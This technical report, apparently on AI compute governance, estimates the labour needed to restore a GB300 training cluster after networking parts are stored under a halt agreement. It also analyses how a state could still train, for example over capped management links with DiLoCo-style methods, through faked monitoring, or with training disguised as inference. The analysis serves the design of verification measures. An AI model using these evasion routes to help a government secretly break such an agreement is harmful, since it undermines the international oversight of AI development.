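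The best published times for this work are for Microsoft's prototype robots. One robot pulls a transceiver out of a switch and hands it to another, which detaches the fibre, inspects and cleans both parts, and reconnects them. The first robot then puts the transceiver back. Hong and colleagues report that the whole cycle takes "a few minutes" and that inspecting eight fibres takes less than 30 seconds, which they say is faster than a well-trained person. Google tracks the hours of labour its installations take, but Mogul and Wilkes give no figures and caution that the time is hard to define because it depends on how many people can work in parallel.

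A reasonable guess is that a person takes one minute to seat a module and two minutes to connect each cable, including finding the label, inspecting both faces, cleaning them if necessary and plugging in. That makes five minutes for a module with two cables. With crews of one, refitting the tray-side modules would take 8,400 crew-hours, and refitting every transceiver in the cluster would take 50,400. The true figures could easily be half or double these. According to Mogul and Wilkes, an extra five minutes on each of 10,000 items adds about a week to an installation, which implies about five people working at any moment, day and night.

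A government in a hurry could restart the cluster faster than the five-minute estimate implies. Without inspection, a technician might fit a module and its two cables in about a minute, which would cut the tray-side work to 1,680 crew-hours. The crew could also connect only one of the two planes at first, which would halve the number of cables but leave each GPU with half its normal bandwidth.

### Taking out the fibre, the switches or the adapters

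Storing the fibre as well would add a great deal of labour. If the cables average 30 metres, all 604,800 would total about 18,000 kilometres. They lie on top of one another in trays above and beside the racks. Google seldom removes old cables from a running network because a technician might pull the wrong one or damage one next to it, so it leaves enough tray space for several generations of cables. Removing cables from a halted cluster would not interrupt traffic, but crews could still crush or kink the fibre.

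Putting the cables back individually would add about 100,000 crew-hours, at ten minutes per cable. Mogul and Wilkes cite cost savings of almost 40%, and weeks of delay avoided, when crews install regular, ready-made bundles. Pulling the bundles apart to remove them would lose that advantage. But fibre is cheap, and a government could shorten the delay by ordering new bundles cut to length before it broke the agreement. NVIDIA also recommends installing spare cables in advance, so some replacements may already be in the trays.

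Some networks have a convenient place to break the connection. Google puts patch panels, boards full of fibre sockets, between groups of switches. Permanent bundles run to the panels, and short jumper cables on the back of the panels determine what connects to what. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Minimal Rewiring*, explain that the panels stand close together, so crews can rewire the network without walking around the whole floor. Removing the jumpers would easily cut the links between groups, and inspectors could seal the area. But operators could reconnect the groups just as quickly, using new jumpers if necessary.

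The switches are harder to replace quietly. NVIDIA's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual* (2026) gives the steps for removing one. The crew unplugs all connectors and power cords, takes off the ground wire and unscrews the side bolts while someone supports the weight. They then slide the switch out and remove its rails and their nuts. Crews can leave the transceivers in their ports and cap the fibre sockets, which saves handling the transceivers twice. Leaving the rails in the rack would also save time.

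Two people could probably remount a switch in half an hour. The average switch in the reference cluster also has about 98 cables to reconnect. At two minutes per cable, each switch would take the pair nearly four hours in total, and all 10,325 switches would take about 39,000 crew-hours. Each switch should also go back to its old position or receive a new configuration. In the OpenAI and Microsoft networks, each switch has a fixed table of routes that installers load once and almost never change.

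All the switches have to be removed, because taking only one layer would leave a usable network. Without the 1,575 super-spine switches, the cluster would still contain connected groups of 32 racks, or 2,304 GPUs each, if it follows Cisco's largest design. Removing the 5,600 leaf switches would cut the normal path between every pair of racks, but Cisco uses the same switch model in the leaf and spine roles, so a crew could build a smaller working network by moving the remaining switches into the leaf role. Even with every switch gone, a crew could run cables directly between trays, because each adapter has two fibre sockets. Data for any rack without a direct cable would then have to pass through machines in between.

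Some newer switches have no separate transceivers to remove, because their manufacturers build the optical parts into the same package as the switch chip, an arrangement known as co-packaged optics. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) notes that this makes the optical engine non-replaceable. A crew therefore has to remove the whole switch from the rack to remove its optics, though the adapters at the other end can still use plug-in modules. If the reference cluster had such switches, 504,000 of its 604,800 transceivers would not be separate items, and a crew could refit the network with far less cleaning.

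Removing the network adapters is the least attractive option. The boards that hold them are inside the compute trays, so a crew would have to slide out all 25,200 trays, open them at a bench and take out 50,400 boards. Refitting the boards would probably take about an hour per tray, since putting the tray back alone takes about half that. When repair crews swap a part, they normally also have to update the network's list of hardware addresses and reinstall firmware. The adapters are difficult to replace, and a cheat could not use copper cables or borrowed switches to get around their removal. But once every tray is out of its rack, storing the whole tray is simpler than removing its adapters.

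| What goes into storage | Items | Rough weight (tonnes) | Unit time | Crew-hours to refit | Likeliest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transceivers in trays | 100,800 | 12 | 5 minutes | 8,400 | New or borrowed modules; copper for short links |
| All transceivers | 604,800 | 73 | 5 minutes | 50,400 | New or borrowed modules; copper for short links |
| All transceivers and fibre | 1,209,600 | 250 | 15 minutes per module and cable | 151,000 | New bundles, cut and labelled in advance |
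| Leaf switches | 5,600 | 170 | 2.9 hours | 16,000 | Spine switches moved down |
| All switches | 10,325 | 310 | 3.8 hours | 39,000 | Switches from other data centres |
| Adapter boards | 50,400 | 50 | 1 hour per tray | 25,000 | Spare trays with their adapters in place |

The weights assume 30 kilograms per switch, 10 grams per metre of cable and 1 kilogram per adapter board. The unit times are estimates based on the steps involved, and only the cleaning estimate draws on published timing.

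### Links that fail after handling

A refitted link can be dead, or it can drop out now and then, which engineers call flapping. Flapping is more troublesome because a link may pass a test and fail an hour later. Dirt is a common cause, and Hong and colleagues explain that its effect can change with temperature, humidity and vibration.

Cables may also start losing data when technicians move them aside to reach a part. Araujo and colleagues report that in OpenAI's and Microsoft's training clusters, repairing one link disturbs its neighbours and makes them flap (repeatedly drop and reconnect), which they call inevitable. In a refit, crews would be working on nearly every link in the hall at once.

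Microsoft's technicians follow a fixed sequence to repair a bad link. They first reseat the transceiver by pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This often works, either because it improves the electrical contact or because it restarts the module. If the link fails again, they clean the transceiver and the fibre. After that they replace the transceivers, then the cable, and finally the adapter or switch. Many faults need several attempts. Ordinary repairs take days from report to completion, while urgent ones take hours.

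Links flap even when nobody has touched them. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) reports that adapters regularly hit an error and reset their links. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) estimates that a transceiver averages hundreds of thousands of hours between flaps and millions of hours before it fails outright. At that rate, the reference cluster's 604,800 transceivers would produce between one and six flaps an hour. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) assumes a rate at least a hundred times higher, ten flaps a minute, for a simulated cluster about two-thirds the size. That figure is deliberately pessimistic but based on real clusters. A few bad links that flap repeatedly could account for much of the gap, since an average per transceiver would hide them. None of these figures comes from a cluster whose crews had just refitted every module, so the rate after long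 storage is unknown and probably higher.

Flapping matters because the GPUs in a training run wait for one another. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* simulated a link failure at an adapter. The slowest exchanges of data took 53% longer if the network needed a tenth of a second to work around the failure, and 260% longer if it needed three-tenths of a second.

The largest operators now tolerate many of these faults. OpenAI and Microsoft use MRC, which spreads each adapter's data over more than a hundred paths and immediately stops using any path that loses data. Engineers leave flapping links between switches in service and treat repairing them as a low priority. One job on 75,000 GPUs started without a list of the broken paths, and MRC found and avoided them within a couple of minutes. In a 50,000-GPU job, a faulty transceiver on a leaf switch made four links flap. Training slowed by about a quarter for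 a minute, then returned to full speed.

A state with such a system could therefore refit the parts between switches carelessly and still train. Faults in the trays' transceivers matter more, because if one flaps, all of its adapter's links drop together and the job fails. Before a large run, the operators check that every adapter port in the job works, and they can leave out trays that fail. Suppose one tray-side transceiver in a hundred is faulty after refitting. With four transceivers to a tray, about 4% of trays would have a fault, or roughly 1,000 of the 25,200. The operators could start with the other 24,200 and repair the rest later, so a cheating government would lose some capacity but very little time. Transceivers that pass the check and begin to flap later would do more damage, because each one could stop the whole run.

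Swapped cables are easier to find than dirty ones. Zhao and colleagues call rewiring the most labour-intensive and error-prone step when Google expands a network, with thousands of links to move each time. Afterwards, Google's software identifies the device at the far end of every cable and checks it against the plan. It then tests the new links for errors, sends technicians to the faulty ones and repeats the audit. Operators increasingly have such a plan in digital form. @Scale (2026), a conference on large computer systems, published an account of software that designs the fibre layout and lists the cables to order.

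A crew that reconnected 201,600 cables to the trays and made one mistake per thousand would leave about 200 in the wrong place. In the OpenAI and Microsoft networks, where the sender sets the route in advance, data sent down a misplaced cable between switches would probably get lost, and MRC would stop using that path as if the link were broken. To fix a misplaced cable at a tray, a technician would have to walk to the rack and swap the cables back, which takes a few minutes once the audit has identified the port.

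## Removing the network inside the rack: NVLink switch trays and cable cartridges

Without its network between racks, the reference cluster becomes 1,400 separate machines, each with 72 GPUs that still work as a unit. To break up those machines, a crew has to remove part of the network inside each rack, either by sliding the NVLink switch trays out of the front or by taking out the cable cartridges behind them. Removing the cartridges is a much bigger job because every tray in the rack is plugged into them.

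### How the 72 GPUs connect

Each GPU in a GB300 rack has 18 NVLink ports, and each port leads to a different switch chip, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). The nine switch trays hold two chips each. Data therefore crosses only one switch chip between any two GPUs, and each GPU can transfer 900 gigabytes a second in each direction. That is nine times the speed of the adapter that connects the GPU to the network between racks.

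All this traffic runs over copper. A pair of copper wires carries 200 gigabits a second in one direction, so each GPU needs 36 pairs to send and 36 to receive, and the rack needs 5,184 pairs in total. Nvidia said that optical transceivers would have added 20 kilowatts to each rack. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, checked this figure and calculated that each rack would have needed 648 transceivers, which would have drawn 19.4 kilowatts and cost about $550,000 before Nvidia's profit margin. The reference cluster would have needed 907,200 of them, 50% more than the network between racks uses. Because Nvidia chose copper, these links have no small modules that a technician could unplug.

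The wires end in dense connectors at the back of the trays. Each GPU has one connector with 72 pairs, and every switch tray has four with 144 pairs each, for a total of 108 connectors per rack. The rack appears to have four cartridges, because Lenovo's installation order has four steps. If so, each cartridge holds 1,296 pairs and joins one GPU in every compute tray to all nine switch trays. The switch trays sit in the middle of the rack, with ten compute trays above and eight below. Norton (2025), an Nvidia engineer, says in the talk *Case Study* that the tight spacing of these 27 trays makes signals cleaner.

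### Taking out the switch trays

A switch tray comes out much like a compute tray, and Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray* calls for the same draining and nitrogen filling. The front of the tray is simpler because only management cables run to it, not fibre.

Each crew needs a lift, an air compressor, a pump, a nitrogen cylinder, two coolant containers and a spill kit. A hundred crews working at once would need about a hundred sets, and inspectors could watch for purchases on that scale.

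Refitting a switch tray also follows the steps for a compute tray. Lenovo's *Install an NVLink switch tray to the rack* lists the compute tray's shipping carton and pallet among the equipment, so both kinds of tray apparently ship in the same packaging. At four to a pallet, the 12,600 switch trays would fill 3,150 pallets, or about 120 lorries.

Lenovo gives no time for either job. An estimate of half an hour for a crew of two, the same as for a compute tray, is probably slightly high because there is no fibre to clean. At that rate, a rack takes four and a half hours and the whole cluster takes 6,300 crew-hours. The nearest official figure is for the stress test that NVIDIA (2025) recommends after servicing, which takes about 20 minutes.

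Locking away switch trays has two advantages over locking away transceivers. Switch trays are harder to replace, because a government would need 25,200 of Nvidia's switch chips to build a new set, and no other supplier's tray fits. An inspector can also see the nine empty slots from the front of the rack. Unlike compute trays, switch trays contain no accelerators, so a thief who stole them would not gain any. The most likely way to evade the measure is to take switch trays from NVL72 racks elsewhere, perhaps ones that the agreement still allows to run.

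An agreement should require the removal of all nine trays, because removing only a few might not disable the network. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide states that the GPUs in each compute tray must communicate with all the switches, which suggests that one missing tray would be enough. But NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows a rack whose resilience setting is "adaptive_bandwidth", and the name implies that the GPUs can keep working with fewer links.

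Some GB200 systems, though not the reference cluster, have cables between racks that make the network easier to split. In a version called NVL36x2, two neighbouring racks hold 36 GPUs each, and 162 copper cables join the fronts of their switch trays. Pulling those cables would split the group of 72 GPUs into two groups of 36 without moving a tray. In 2024 Patel and colleagues expected most early buyers to choose this version, because few data centres could power and cool a full NVL72 rack.

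### Reaching the parts behind the trays

According to NVIDIA's description of the GB200 rack, the cable cartridges, busbar and coolant manifolds are at the back. Each compute tray plugs into all three as it slides in. A crew can therefore remove any part behind the trays for storage only after taking out the accelerators, but a technician can reach the transceivers and switch trays from the front without moving the compute trays.

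Lenovo's *Remove a cable cartridge from the rack* follows this rule strictly. The crew removes all 18 compute trays and all nine switch trays, then disconnects the power whip, the heavy cable that feeds the rack, which may take two people to pull out. Next, the crew loosens 54 screws in a set order, lifts away the bracket that holds the cartridges and pulls the cartridges out. This stage requires only a torque screwdriver and two bits. Lenovo gives the same lifting warning for trays and cartridges, covering loads of 18 to 55 kilograms.

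The cartridges are comparatively easy to store. They are part of what NVIDIA's *MNNVL User Guide* calls a "passive backplane assembly", so they have no coolant to drain or nitrogen pressure to check. They mainly need dust covers, dry air and protection from knocks.

Refitting is slower because the crew must check every connector. In Lenovo's *Install a cable cartridge to the rack*, two people lift the cartridge onto a clean surface and lay it upside down on foam. They take off one dust cover at a time, inspect the connector and replace the cover immediately. They must not use the cartridge if any connector is damaged, missing or dirty. They then remove the edge covers, line the cartridge up with guide rails at the top and bottom, and slide it in with the dust covers still on. The bracket fits over four guide pins. The crew tightens its four corner screws first, then the other fifty, all to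 26 inch-pounds, a firm twist of a screwdriver. Finally, they put back the trays and the power whip.

Lenovo doesn't give a time for this either. If a crew of two spends half a minute on each of the 108 connectors, inspection takes nearly an hour, and the covers, cartridges and screws might take another. At two hours per rack, the cluster would take 2,800 crew-hours. Refitting all 27 trays takes most of the labour, at 13.5 hours per rack.

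A hurried crew might unplug the trays but leave them in their slots, then work on the cartridges from behind. A tray probably has to slide forward only a few centimetres to unplug, and NVIDIA describes the cartridges as accessible from the rear. Lenovo's procedure does not allow this shortcut, and it may not work with the bracket in place. If it did work, the cartridges would be much quicker to refit than these estimates suggest.

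The need to unplug the trays could also make the halt more secure. Once the cartridges were in storage, the state could put its compute trays back in the racks, where they would still get power and coolant. To restart the full rack, it would have to take every compute tray out again, fit the cartridges, and put the trays back. Assuming a quarter of an hour per compute tray, with the coolant left inside and the transceivers pulled out with their fibres attached, the job would take 11 hours per rack if the switch trays were in storage too. The state would need Nvidia to confirm that the trays run safely with nothing plugged into their NVLink connectors.

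| What goes into storage | Items | Crew-hours per rack to refit | Crew-hours for the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch trays | 12,600 | 4.5 | 6,300 |
| Switch trays and cartridges, with compute trays back in the racks | 18,200 | 11 | 15,400 |
| Switch trays, cartridges and compute trays | 43,400 | 15.5 | 21,700 |

All the times in this table are estimates.

Cartridges are easier to replace secretly than switch trays because they contain no chips. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had three suppliers for the connectors and cables, and that most of the cost lay in the connectors, which must keep thousands of neighbouring signals from interfering with one another. A government with a capable electronics industry could perhaps have copies made. It would then not need the cartridges in the depot, but its crews would still have to unplug every tray to install the copies.

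### Faults after refitting

The copper connections gave trouble even in racks that nobody had taken apart. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball (2025) wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the GB200's backplane, the cable cartridges at the back of the rack, was still not very reliable after a long burn-in, in which new equipment is run hard to expose early faults. They urged Nvidia to insist on stricter tests before suppliers handed over racks. The racks were new then, but in February 2026, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) still blamed the roughly 5,000 cables for reliability problems at scale in *Vera Rubin*.

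In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, most of one operator's NVLink faults came from NVLink switch failures, which showed up as XID 149 errors. Neither account involves refitted racks, but together they suggest that a crew should expect trouble from both the stored switch trays and the copper cables behind them.

Handling can also cause damage. A tray's NVLink connectors meet the cartridge out of sight at the back of the rack, so a technician who pushes a tray in slightly askew, or with grit on a contact, may bend a pin without noticing. A crooked cartridge would be worse, because 27 trays plug into it.

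Suppose one connector in a thousand is damaged and the inspection misses it. Refitting only the switch trays involves 36 connectors per rack, so about 50 of the 1,400 racks would have a fault. Refitting everything involves 108 per rack, so about 140 would. If the damaged connector is on a tray, the crew can swap the tray. If it is on a cartridge, they have to empty the rack again, which would take two people a couple of working days. A government in a hurry would probably leave those racks out and train on the other 90%.

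Finding the fault can also take time. Lenovo's technicians run a command that displays the status of each GPU's links. According to Lenovo's *GPU problems*, a status of "Unknown" can mean a fault in the GPU, the switch tray or the cable cartridge, so the crew may have to swap parts until the fault goes away. They would naturally start with the trays. Patel and Nishball reported that operators complained that the tools for diagnosing backplane errors lagged behind the hardware. After a successful repair, the rack's management software should list 72 healthy GPUs.

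Mismatched software can stop a rack even if all its connectors are sound. NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 NVL72 Release Notes* for version 1.0.6 require operators to upgrade every component in the rack, including the switches, to that release or a later one. Otherwise NVLink Recovery, which is on by default, may behave unpredictably. If switch trays spent three years in a depot while the compute trays kept running and receiving updates, their software would no longer match. The crew would have to update 12,600 switch trays, though they could update many at once over the management network.

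Returning switch trays to the wrong racks could also leave one rack with two NVLink network controllers and another with none, because only one tray in each rack runs the program that controls the network. Labels on the trays would prevent this at almost no cost. If a switch tray reports a fatal fault, NVIDIA recommends a reboot and then, if the fault persists, contacting NVIDIA, which might refuse to help a government that had just broken an agreement.

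### What changes with Vera Rubin

Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, now in full production, keep the copper cartridges behind the trays, so the general rule still holds. They also use the same number of cables, although each GPU can exchange twice as much data. Chu and colleagues explain that each pair of wires now carries signals in both directions at once. A circuit at each end has to subtract its own outgoing signal from what it receives, and a slight timing error can break the link. A worn or dusty contact that a GB300 rack would tolerate might therefore cause a fault in a Vera Rubin rack.

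The switch trays change more. Each holds four switch chips instead of two, and its NVLink signals run through the circuit board instead of internal cables. Technicians can swap a tray while the rack is running. Aubrey, in *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, writes that the rack keeps working with some trays missing and reroutes traffic when a switch goes offline. That helps with repairs, but a halt agreement that removed only some of the switch trays would leave a working rack. A government that was restarting could also use a rack before the last trays were back.

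StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* reports that the new design makes "assembly and servicing" 18 times faster, but that figure, like Nvidia's own speed figures, is based on factory assembly of a compute tray. Refitting a cable cartridge still requires unplugging 27 trays.

A later rack called Kyber will replace the cartridges with a rigid board between the compute trays at the front and the switch trays behind them. To remove the board, a crew would probably have to unplug the trays on both sides. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra slips to 2028* (Tom's Hardware, July 2026) reported a delay of more than a year, so any halt that began before Kyber ships would have to deal with cartridges.

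## What the accelerators can still do with each part missing

Without power, GPUs can't compute and lose the models in their memory, although the copies on storage drives survive. Without cooling, GPUs overheat and shut down. Removing either one stops both large training runs and inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

The effect of removing either of the two networks is harder to judge because 100,800 working GPUs remain in the hall. Whether large training runs stop depends on how much data the GPUs must exchange and what other routes the data can take.

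### Why training needs more traffic than inference

Training and inference may both need dozens of GPUs working closely together, since a large model does not fit on one GPU. In training, these groups of GPUs must also communicate with each other at every step to combine their gradients, the proposed changes to the model, whereas in inference each group has its own copy of the model and can work independently.

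Training needs about a hundred thousand times as much traffic as inference, according to an estimate by Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin in MIRI's July 2026 report on interconnect limits. Their training example is DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each group has to send and receive about 1.3 terabytes of gradients at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, that averages about 270 gigabytes a second in both directions together, which they round to 10^11 bytes. For inference, they assume at most 10,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second per GPU. At two bytes per token, a rack of 72 GPUs needs 1.4 megabytes a second, or roughly 10^6 bytes.

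Storing only the main network's transceivers would not be enough to halt training. The second network, which carries stored data and users' requests, still provides about 22 gigabits a second per GPU in Cisco's larger designs. That is nearly 200 gigabytes a second per rack in each direction, and training DeepSeek-R1 needs about 134 by the estimate above. An operator could send the gradients over the second network and train at close to normal speed. Halting training would also require removing that network or limiting its traffic to what inference needs.

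### The July 2026 experiment

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also measured the difference on real hardware. They used two machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, an older Nvidia model. The GPUs within a machine could exchange about 32 gigabytes a second, and a 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the machines. A small program on each machine recorded the traffic every 15 seconds.

Researchers trained two language models, one of them Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, across four GPUs. Traffic between the machines averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. For inference they ran a 70-billion-parameter text model, an image generator and a video generator. Text needed about 10 kilobytes a second. Images needed the most, with bursts of around 700 kilobytes a second at one request every two seconds, while video needed less because each clip takes so long to compute. The researchers proposed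 a limit of 1 megabyte a second, which would let all three kinds of inference run. Loading a model onto the GPUs briefly exceeds the limit, so inspectors would have to make an exception.

They then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method published in 2023. Each machine trains alone for many steps, 500 in this case, before the machines combine their results. This cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. Their monitor still detected the run, because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

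That result is better evidence about an alarm than about a physical limit. The DiLoCo run sent its data in bursts because the link was fast enough to carry them. On a link limited to 1 megabyte a second, the DiLoCo run's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours and the ordinary run's 10 terabytes almost four months. At the measured 2 gigabytes a second, the ordinary run would have moved its data in about 83 minutes. Compared with that time, the limit would slow the DiLoCo run by a factor of about 20 and the ordinary run by about 2,000.

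The experiment was also far from realistic. It used four GPUs and models small enough to fit on one or two of them. It left out the techniques that companies use to speed up inference, and it did not cover research experiments, which take up a large share of real chip use. The monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could have faked the readings. The operator could also have sent data between the 15-second samples until a separate alarm went off at 2 gigabytes an hour. Removing hardware avoids the problem of faked readings, because an inspector can see an empty port.

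### How much one rack can train by itself

If a state removes every network that leaves the rack, each rack's 72 GPUs can still work as a unit with 20 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 takes about 8 terabytes for the weights and the optimiser's running averages, at about 12 bytes per parameter. The model would therefore fit in one rack, and the remaining constraint would be speed.

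NVIDIA lists the GB300 rack at 720 petaflops (720 × 10^15 operations a second) in the 8-bit number format. That figure assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications, which ordinary training does not allow, so the usable peak is 360 petaflops. As a check, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts 51,000 of the older GB200 racks at 2 × 10^22 operations a second, or about 390 petaflops each, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* confirms that the newer rack is no faster in this format.

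Real training runs use only part of that peak. At 30%, the share that Epoch AI assumes, the rack does 1.08 × 10^17 useful operations a second and reaches the draft agreement's limit of 10^24 in 107 days, or 64 days at 50%. In the more precise 16-bit format, the chips run half as fast, so these times double. At 30%, the whole reference cluster, with its networks intact, would reach the limit in 1.8 hours.

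Isolating the racks thus lengthens the violation from an afternoon to over three months, which is a large gain. But 1,400 racks could train 1,400 separate models during those months, and the models that one rack can train are getting better. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, at predicting unseen text with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic puts that computation at half of what GPT-3 took, or about 1.6 × 10^23 operations. One isolated rack could do that in 17 days at 30% utilisation.

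Seventeen days is probably too optimistic. Magic also gives a price of about $0.5 million, which would buy about 167,000 GPU-hours at an assumed $3 an hour, and one rack would take 97 days to supply them. Either way, a government that knew Magic's methods could train a model of that quality on a single rack without putting a transceiver back, and the training run would stay well below the limit of 10^24.

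### Training over slow links

A state that removed only the main network would still have other networks it could use. According to NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems*, a GB200 installation also has a network for users and storage, and several more for installing software, monitoring the hardware and controlling the NVLink switches. Some of the management ports run at only 1 gigabit a second.

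Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary training of a model like DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections, at 60 megabits a second, would take about 5,000 years. The run needs some 235,000 updates, and each would take eight days to send.

DiLoCo avoids most of that traffic. Each group of GPUs starts from the same model and trains on its own data for a set number of steps. It then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The groups average these differences and apply the average as if it were one large gradient. Every group then starts again from the result. Combining results every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. Epoch AI reports only a small loss of quality at that setting in the original DiLoCo tests.

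Newer versions send the model in pieces, so traffic is lower and steadier, without the spikes that gave away the run in the MIRI experiment. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) adds a central program that merges whatever results have arrived, so no group of chips has to wait for a slow or broken one. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, eight groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training. Quality matched conventional training in models of up to 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a real run that trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. The system's tolerance for failure would suit a government that restarted training in a hurry with many bad links.

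*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest completed training run over ordinary internet connections. Volunteers, rewarded through a blockchain, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 took part at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. Each participant trained for 20 minutes and then sent only the most important changes to the model, which shrank the data more than 146-fold. The exchange took about 70 seconds, so the GPUs were busy 94.5% of the time. These calculations assume downloads at 500 megabits a second and uploads at 110. The model scored roughly as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a centrally trained model from 2023, although the two used different data.

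Participants can also use weaker hardware if they split the model between them, so that no machine has to hold all of it. Epoch AI reports that the company Pluralis Research trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way through a network of volunteers.

Covenant-72B, the record internet training run, took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. One isolated GB300 rack could do the same work in 51 days, so the run does not prove that 1,400 racks could train together over slow links. Epoch AI nevertheless expects that bandwidth will not be the obstacle for some time. It thinks internet training is held back by the difficulty of gathering enough chips, which a state with the reference cluster has already done.

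The management ports would probably be fast enough. If each compute tray kept one 1-gigabit port, a rack could send 2.25 gigabytes a second. Per GPU, that is four times the download speed assumed for Covenant-72B and 18 times the upload speed. With ten-second steps and an exchange every 100 steps, exchanges would be about 17 minutes apart. A rack could send all of DeepSeek-R1's changes, uncompressed, in about ten minutes. The switches above the ports may carry much less than the ports can send, but compression would make up for at least some of the difference.

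The number of groups has a larger effect. Going from one group to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as many operations for the same quality. The same rule gives a factor of about four with each of 1,400 racks as a group, so a run of 10^26 operations would take the reference cluster roughly a month instead of eight days. These estimates go far beyond the tests they are based on, which used only a handful of groups. *SPICE* (2026) limits the loss of quality from adding groups by having each group exchange fewer parameters with more partners.

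A month is still a short delay, and a cheating government would not spend it waiting for transceivers. It could start training over the management network on the first day and switch to the main network as crews finished installing them. Scher and Thiergart worried in 2024 that distributed training would let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each combine for one large run, and 1,400 racks in one hall are easier to connect than separate sites.

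An agreement that stores transceivers therefore needs a cap on the networks that remain, and the cap of 1 megabyte a second leaves less margin than it seems to. At that speed, DeepSeek-R1's uncompressed changes would take over 15 days to leave a rack. The compression used for Covenant-72B would shrink them to about 18 gigabytes, which would take five hours to send. A rack that exchanged results every 500 steps would finish those steps in 83 minutes, so sending would be about four times too slow, even before the rack received anything from the others. Compression and infrequent exchange together have cut a 100,000-fold gap to less than tenfold. Negotiators could not lower the cap much to restore the margin, because a busy rack already needs 1.4 megabytes a second for inference.

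### Without the NVLink switches

Removing the switch trays has a different effect, because the network between racks still reaches every GPU. NVIDIA's documents imply, but don't state, that the four GPUs in one compute tray can't communicate directly over NVLink without the switch trays. In NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, the connections between all 72 GPUs run through the switch trays, which leaves a GPU no NVLink port for a direct link to its neighbour. Lenovo advises suspecting the switch tray or the cable cartridge when a link inside one compute tray fails, which makes sense only if the data leaves the tray and comes back.

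The GPUs would therefore lose NVLink even within their own tray, but they could still exchange data by slower routes. One is the main network, which runs at a ninth of NVLink's speed and, according to NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies*, carries traffic between GPUs "within and across the trays". Data could also pass through the tray's CPUs.

Storing only the NVLink switch trays would slow large training runs but not stop them. The main network would still connect the cluster as 25,200 servers with four GPUs each. Training would slow down most for models that have to be split across dozens of GPUs. The A100 machines in the MIRI experiment trained without any NVLink. Inference would also continue, since NVIDIA calculates that a single four-GPU tray can hold a model of up to 1.92 trillion parameters at four bits each.

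Removing the switch trays becomes useful once the network between racks is gone too, because each compute tray would then be isolated. A compute tray has about as much computing power as ten H100s, which is below the draft agreement's threshold of 16. At 30% utilisation, it would need more than five years to perform 10^24 operations.

| What is missing | Largest group that can train together | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Inference |
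|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,800 GPUs | 1.8 hours | Yes |
| Main network between racks | 100,800 GPUs, over slow links | Probably hours, with some loss of quality | Yes |
| Main network, with the others capped | 72 GPUs, or more if compression improves | 107 days | Yes |
| NVLink switch trays | 100,800 GPUs, in servers of four | Hours, at lower utilisation | Yes, but slower for large models |
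| Main network and switch trays, with the other networks capped | 4 GPUs | 5.3 years | Models that fit in one tray |
| Power or cooling | None | Never | No |

The times assume 30% of peak speed in the 8-bit format.

### Training that looks like inference

These estimates all concern pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and every parameter changes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin doubt that interconnect limits would work as well against two other methods, and they leave both for future research.

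One is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the work is inference, which isolated racks can still do. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a Prime Intellect project that used this method to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines on the internet generated the attempts, using four times as much computing power as the machines that did the training. The machines generating attempts could use a version of the model that was a few updates old, so slow links did little harm.

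On the reference cluster, one rack could do the training while the other 1,399 sent it their attempts as text. Sending the updated model back would be harder. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take nearly eight days to reach a rack over a connection capped at 1 megabyte a second.

The second method, LoRA, could remove that obstacle. It trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model fixed, so the racks need to exchange only the added ones. If these were a thousandth of the model's size, an update would take about 11 minutes at one byte per parameter. The cap would then hardly slow the work, and the traffic would look much like that of a rack answering users. To rule out this kind of training, an inspector would need to see what the racks were computing, or the state would have to store a part that inference also needs.

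## Removing power distribution

A rack without power can do neither training nor inference, so removing its power equipment also prevents training that looks like inference. Each rack has its own power equipment, so a state could remove it from 1,300 of the reference cluster's racks and leave 100 running for the cluster's users. Those 100 racks could still do either kind of work, so this approach controls only how many racks run.

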